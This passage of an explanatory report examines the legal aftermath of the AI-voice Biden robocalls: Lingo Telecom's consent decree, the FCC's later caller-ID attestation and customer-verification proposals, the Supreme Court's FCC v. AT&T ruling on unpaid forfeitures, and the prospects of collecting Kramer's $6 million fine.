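Lingo must also refuse cryptocurrency, gift cards and cash as payment for calls. It had 30 days to appoint a senior manager as compliance officer. The officer must already know the STIR/SHAKEN rules and must certify the company's compliance reports under penalty of perjury. The first report was due after 90 days, the second after a year, and the rest are due annually. Lingo must report any breach within 15 days of discovering it. These duties last 36 months, until August 2027, and the FCC may add a year for each breach.

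Of the settlement's terms, the limit on level A most directly addresses what went wrong. It would have barred Lingo from giving level A to any call showing the former party chair's number, whatever Life had certified. It also disadvantages some honest customers, because a business that gets its number from another phone company can receive at most level B from Lingo, even if it can prove that the number is its own.

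The customer checks would probably have made less difference in January 2024. They apply to the company that buys service from Lingo, and Life was an established business. Kramer had hired Voice Broadcasting, not Life, so Life's corporate records would not have mentioned him. Tech Brew reports that both Life and Lingo had received earlier robocall warnings, but the decree requires Lingo to look only for final rulings against a customer.

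Enforcement Bureau chief Loyaan Egal said in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that phone companies are "the first line of defense" against cloned voices combined with false caller ID. The decree strengthened Lingo's defenses but did not bind any other company.

### From one company's promises to general rules

The first related change to the general rules came later in 2024, when the FCC settled how phone companies may use outside firms to sign their calls. A company may hire someone else to do the technical work, but it must decide the attestation level itself and sign with its own certificate. As in the Lingo notice, the FCC refused to let a phone company hand its judgment to someone else. The rule would not have changed the New Hampshire calls, because Lingo signed them under its own policy.

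In April 2026, the FCC asked in *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) whether originating providers should have to collect each new or renewing customer's name, address, government identification number and a second phone number. Customers who make many calls might also have to explain what the service is for and supply company records. The FCC cited the Lingo decree as a model for some of these checks. Providers might have to keep the information for four years after a customer leaves. The FCC also proposed a starting penalty of $2,500 for each call that results from a provider's failure to know its customer. At that rate, the 2,000 calls in the Lingo notice would have led to a proposed fine of $5 million. All three commissioners then in office voted for the proposal (FCC, 2026).

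The May 2026 proposal on attestation addresses Simington's objection more directly. It would write levels A, B and C into the FCC's rules and specify how a provider may verify a number. The provider could have assigned the number itself, as in Lingo's decree, or it could rely on a delegate certificate, a digital credential from the company that assigned the number. The caller's own phone company could present this certificate to the originating provider. Honest callers could then receive level A for a number from another company, which would remove much of the decree's burden on them. A general promise to use only verified numbers, which the FCC described as "essentially the mechanism that Lingo Telecom used", would not count.

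By then the FCC had evidence that the problem went well beyond Lingo. It quoted Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, as saying that 48 percent of illegal calls carry level A. The American Bankers Association had found that more than half of 12,900 calls falsely displaying the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and health care providers carried level A or B. Both organizations have an interest in stricter checks, and their figures do not show how often providers were careless rather than dishonest. Still, the figures suggest that phone companies cannot safely treat level A as proof that a number is genuine. The industry body that controls access to signing certificates has done little on its own initiative. It told FCC staff that, apart from cases where the FCC had acted first, it had permanently withdrawn a company's access only over unpaid fees or missing revenue data.

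These changes were still proposals in July 2026, when the FCC summarized them in *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). The general duty to take "affirmative, effective measures" remained in force, without a list of required checks. The FCC does not appear to have taken further action against Lingo, which remains bound by stricter terms than its competitors.

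## Whether the $6 million can be collected

When the FCC fined Kramer, Chairwoman Rosenworcel told anyone who floods phones with such calls that "we will find you and you will pay". But the order itself only gave Kramer until 30 October 2024 to pay, after which the case "may be referred" to the Justice Department. Nextgov's *Mastermind behind Biden AI robocalls fined $6M by FCC* (2024) reported this as "will be referred".

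Kramer had refused to pay by December 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). As of 6 December 2026 there was no public record of a later payment or of a Justice Department suit to collect the fine. It is unclear whether the FCC has referred the case.

Kramer doesn't yet have to pay. On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 8–1 in FCC v. AT&T that an FCC forfeiture order creates no duty to pay. The duty arises only if the Justice Department sues under section 504 of the Communications Act and wins.

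### What the Supreme Court decided

The case followed from SEC v. Jarkesy (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had imposed civil penalties for fraud through in-house proceedings. It could collect them immediately, for example by garnishing wages, without a jury ever deciding whether the person had broken the law. The Supreme Court held that this violated the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in many civil suits.

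The FCC also finds facts and sets fines without a jury, so phone companies challenged its fines on the same ground. In 2024 it ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both companies paid and then appealed, and the appeals courts disagreed with each other. The Fifth Circuit threw out AT&T's fine because the FCC had already "adjudged guilt, and levied punishment" before any jury could hear the case. The Second Circuit upheld Verizon's fine because the order alone could not make the company pay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the D.C. Circuit had also upheld fines against T-Mobile and Sprint.

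In the Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the Second Circuit, writing that the Seventh Amendment doesn't require a jury at any particular stage, as long as a party can insist on one before its legal obligations become final. An FCC order does not make them final. The FCC cannot seize property or place a lien on it, the unpaid sum earns no interest, and the law sets no penalty for failing to pay. The FCC also cannot hold an unpaid order against its recipient in other proceedings, although it may consider the underlying facts again.

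If the Justice Department sues, the defendant is entitled to a trial de novo, in which, Roberts wrote, "it is as if the Commission never found any facts at all". The order's only legal effect is to let the department file the suit. The FCC kept its power to issue fines by accepting that they are not binding until a court agrees.

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with this account of how the law should work in future but dissented, objecting that the carriers got no relief after paying more than $100 million under orders that looked mandatory. The FCC had written that payment "shall be made" within 30 days, and it used the same sentence in Kramer's order. Thomas also doubted that the carriers could have counted on a full trial if they had refused to pay. Many courts had not let defendants in section 504 suits contest the FCC's legal conclusions, and no carrier had ever received a jury trial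 in such a suit.

### Simington's dissent from the fine

Commissioner Simington dissented from the Kramer order without giving a reason in it, but he had recently announced a general policy. In a case about toy advertisements during a children's program, he wrote that after Jarkesy he was "obligated to dissent from any decision purporting to impose a monetary forfeiture". Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Jarkesy Ruling Popping up in FCC Enforcement Actions* (2024) reports that he meant to keep dissenting until the FCC worked out the limits of its authority. Radio World's *Simington Dissents Are Due to Concern Over FCC's Forfeitures* reports that his office cited the same statement to explain his dissents in pirate and amateur radio cases.

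This probably explains why he approved the notice against Kramer in May 2024 but opposed the fine in September, since the Supreme Court decided Jarkesy in June. His vote is therefore poor evidence that he doubted the case against Kramer. Communications Daily's *Simington Vows Dissent From All Cash Forfeitures Post-Jarkesy in Kidvid Fine Opposition* (2024) notes that he did not dispute the violations in the advertising case either.

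FCC v. AT&T removes Kramer's main objection because it lets the FCC keep issuing these orders without a jury. But "purporting to impose" turned out to be a fair description of what the orders do.

### What a suit against Kramer would involve

The ruling applies to Kramer's fine because the Truth in Caller ID Act makes its penalties recoverable through section 504, and the FCC used the same notice procedure against him as against the carriers. The Justice Department has five years from the order, until late September 2029, to sue, but it is not obliged to. The Congressional Research Service expects the department to weigh its resources, the evidence and its other priorities when the FCC asks it to sue. *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) also describes a larger role for the department. If more companies now refuse to pay, Kramer's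 case will compete with theirs for the department's attention.

The government would have to show that Kramer probably caused a false number to appear on the calls, knew it was false, and intended to defraud or cause harm. It could not rely on the FCC's findings, but it could show a jury the evidence behind them:

- Kramer's emails to Voice Broadcasting, including his instruction about which number to display.
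- The recording of his interview with federal and state investigators, in which he explained why he chose that number.
- Life's confirmation that the calls displayed it, and a declaration by an FCC employee on how staff verified 3,000 of them.
- Sworn statements by the former party chair and the magician, filed in the League of Women Voters' suit.

Kramer also testified about the calls at his criminal trial. Because so much of the evidence is in his own words, he could hardly deny what he did and would have to argue mainly about his intent.

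Kramer's silence before the FCC does not count as an admission. The Supreme Court said that anyone who receives a forfeiture order can either appeal it or do nothing. Kramer's time to appeal ran out in 2024, but he could still contest his liability in a section 504 suit. He could probably also contest the size of the fine and, for the first time, offer evidence that he cannot pay it.

Kramer may also be able to challenge the FCC's reading of the Act. He lives in New Orleans, where a suit would fall within the Fifth Circuit. That court held in United States v. Stevens (2012) that district courts could review only the factual basis of an FCC fine. In FCC v. AT&T, the Supreme Court wrote that defendants may contest the FCC's legal conclusions too, though it did not expressly overrule Stevens. Kramer could then argue that the FCC was wrong to apply "knowingly" to the person who spoofs a number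 rather than to the caller ID service. It is still unclear how far such challenges can go. Five days after the Supreme Court's decision, the Ninth Circuit wrote that any attack by the robocaller Scott Rhodes on the FCC's regulations themselves was "likely foreclosed" by its own precedent.

Kramer has a right to a jury in a section 504 suit, but his case may never reach one. Ignoring the suit would hurt him much more than ignoring the FCC, because the judge could enter a default judgment without calling a jury. Even if he fought it, the judge could rule without a trial on finding no real dispute about the important facts, as happened to Rhodes.

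### The acquittal in New Hampshire

In June 2025, a Belknap County jury acquitted Kramer of all the state charges, which were voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, according to Connecticut Public's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The verdict does not bar a federal civil suit, because the federal government was not a party to the state's case, spoofing was not the offense charged, and a civil claim doesn't require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

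At trial, Kramer argued that the state's voter suppression law did not cover the primary because it was a meaningless straw poll, which New Hampshire held in defiance of the Democratic National Committee. The party still seated the state's delegates at its convention. Kramer's argument would not help him in a spoofing case, because the Truth in Caller ID Act applies whether or not there is an election.

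The jurors may have accepted the straw-poll argument, or they may have sympathized with Kramer, who testified that he wanted to warn the country about AI. They may also have found it harder to see Biden as a candidate because his name wasn't printed on the ballot. If sympathy played a part, government lawyers would do better to focus on the harm to the former chair than on the voters, because wanting AI regulated is a poor excuse for deliberately sending other people's complaints to the former chair's phone.

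### From a judgment to actual money

The case against Rhodes is the closest parallel, since it also involved spoofed political robocalls by an individual. The FCC fined him in January 2021, and the Justice Department sued that September at the FCC's request (*Complaint for Recovery of Civil Monetary Forfeiture and Injunctive Relief*, 2021). In October 2023, the department asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. According to its *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction Against Man*, the judge reviewed the evidence afresh and awarded the full $9.9 million. The court also ordered Rhodes not to break the robocall and spoofing laws again.

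The Ninth Circuit upheld the judgment in June 2026, almost five and a half years after the fine. The court rejected Rhodes's First Amendment defense because the government had punished him for deceptive caller ID, not for his political views. Kramer's defense would probably be rejected too if he claimed his call was political speech.

| | Rhodes | Wohl and Burkman | Kramer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC fine | $9,918,000 in January 2021 | $5,134,500 in 2023 | $6,000,000 in September 2024 |
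| Justice Department suit | September 2021 | None on public record by 6 December 2026 | None on public record by 6 December 2026 |
| Outcome in court | Full amount awarded, upheld in June 2026 | None | None |
| Last date to sue | Met | 2028 | Late September 2029 |

The department sued Rhodes eight months after his fine, while more than two years have passed since Kramer's. There is also no public record that Jacob Wohl and John Burkman have paid their FCC fine for deceptive election calls in 2020. That fine is older than Kramer's, so the department will have to decide first whether to sue over it.

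A judgment would give the government powers that the FCC lacks, such as seizing property, but the government could still collect only what the debtor has. The Justice Department's announcement about Rhodes reports a judgment but doesn't mention a payment. The government has generally collected very little in robocall cases. Harton (2019) describes a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that the FCC had fined robocallers and other telemarketers $208 million over about four years, of which the government had collected $6,790.

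The Journal also found that the government had collected about $121 million of $1.5 billion in penalties since 2004, according to In Compliance's *Report Says Most Robocall-Related Fines Are Not Being Paid*. That 8 percent is much better, but the money came from cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency with its own enforcement powers. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2023), as quoted by Commsrisk, acknowledged that the Justice Department had collected nothing in 2022 or the first eleven months of 2023 in the robocall and spoofing cases the FCC had referred.

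An FCC spokesman told the Journal that many of the people the agency fines are individuals or small operators who cannot pay in full (Boing Boing, 2019). Others may put their money out of reach. Senator Ben Ray Luján complained at an October 2023 hearing that "the company dissolves and moves assets elsewhere" (Solomon, 2023, *FCC robocall enforcement does little to stop illegal calls, Senate hears*). He wanted Congress to give the FCC more power. Congress could let the agency bring its own collection suits, which would end its dependence on the Justice Department, but the FCC still could not collect money that defendants do not have.

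Kramer's finances are unknown. The government would have a good chance of winning a judgment against him, but there is little reason to expect one political consultant to pay the full $6 million. The department can settle for less, and a partial payment seems the most it could realistically expect.

### The voters' own suit

The League of Women Voters and three New Hampshire voters sued Kramer and the three companies that had helped transmit the calls, which they could do without the FCC. While Kramer awaited his criminal trial, the Justice Department filed a statement defending their right to sue, according to ABC News' *Justice Department defends group's right to sue over AI robocalls*. On 21 November 2025 the judge entered the default judgment against Kramer, ordering him to pay each voter $7,500 and forbidding him to do the same thing again anywhere in the country. Coverage of the judgment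 mentions no award against the companies.

Kramer told Insurance Journal that he would not pay this $22,500 either. He said he had not responded to the suit because he "was already acquitted on 22 counts". This cannot be the whole explanation, because he seems to have known about the suit more than a year before he was acquitted. In a sworn statement described in CyberScoop's *Democratic operative behind Biden AI robocall says lawsuit won't 'get anywhere'*, the former party chair said Kramer phoned on 14 March 2024 and accused the former chair of being behind the suit. By mid-April, the plaintiffs' lawyers had tried seven times to deliver the court papers to him or his representatives in New York, Louisiana and Florida.

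Kramer is legally required to pay the voters' $22,500 award because it is a court judgment, but he is not yet legally required to pay the FCC's $6 million fine. The voters' lawyers said they would consider further action if he refused to pay. They could find it as hard as the government to locate his assets, but he is more likely to be able to afford the smaller sum.

### Whether an unpaid fine deters anyone

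The FCC spokesman defended uncollected fines in 2019 by saying they "penalize bad conduct and deter future misconduct". New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, predicted that Kramer's fine would send "a strong deterrent signal". A fine attracts publicity even if nobody pays it, and its target faces a possible lawsuit for five years. A consultant who depends on respectable campaigns for work might reasonably want to avoid both.

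This argument is strongest for companies that have to keep dealing with the FCC. AT&T and Verizon argued that no carrier wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator", and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million rather than fight. Kramer doesn't run a phone company and has openly refused to pay. He also wanted attention, so publicity about the $6 million fine may have helped his cause as much as it punished him. FCC v. AT&T weakens the threat further, since anyone who receives a forfeiture order now knows they can wait to see whether the Justice Department sues.

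For that reason a suit against Kramer could be worthwhile even if it recovered little money. It would show other callers that the five-year threat is real. The government could also ask for an order like the one against Rhodes, so that Kramer could be punished for contempt of court if he spoofed calls again.
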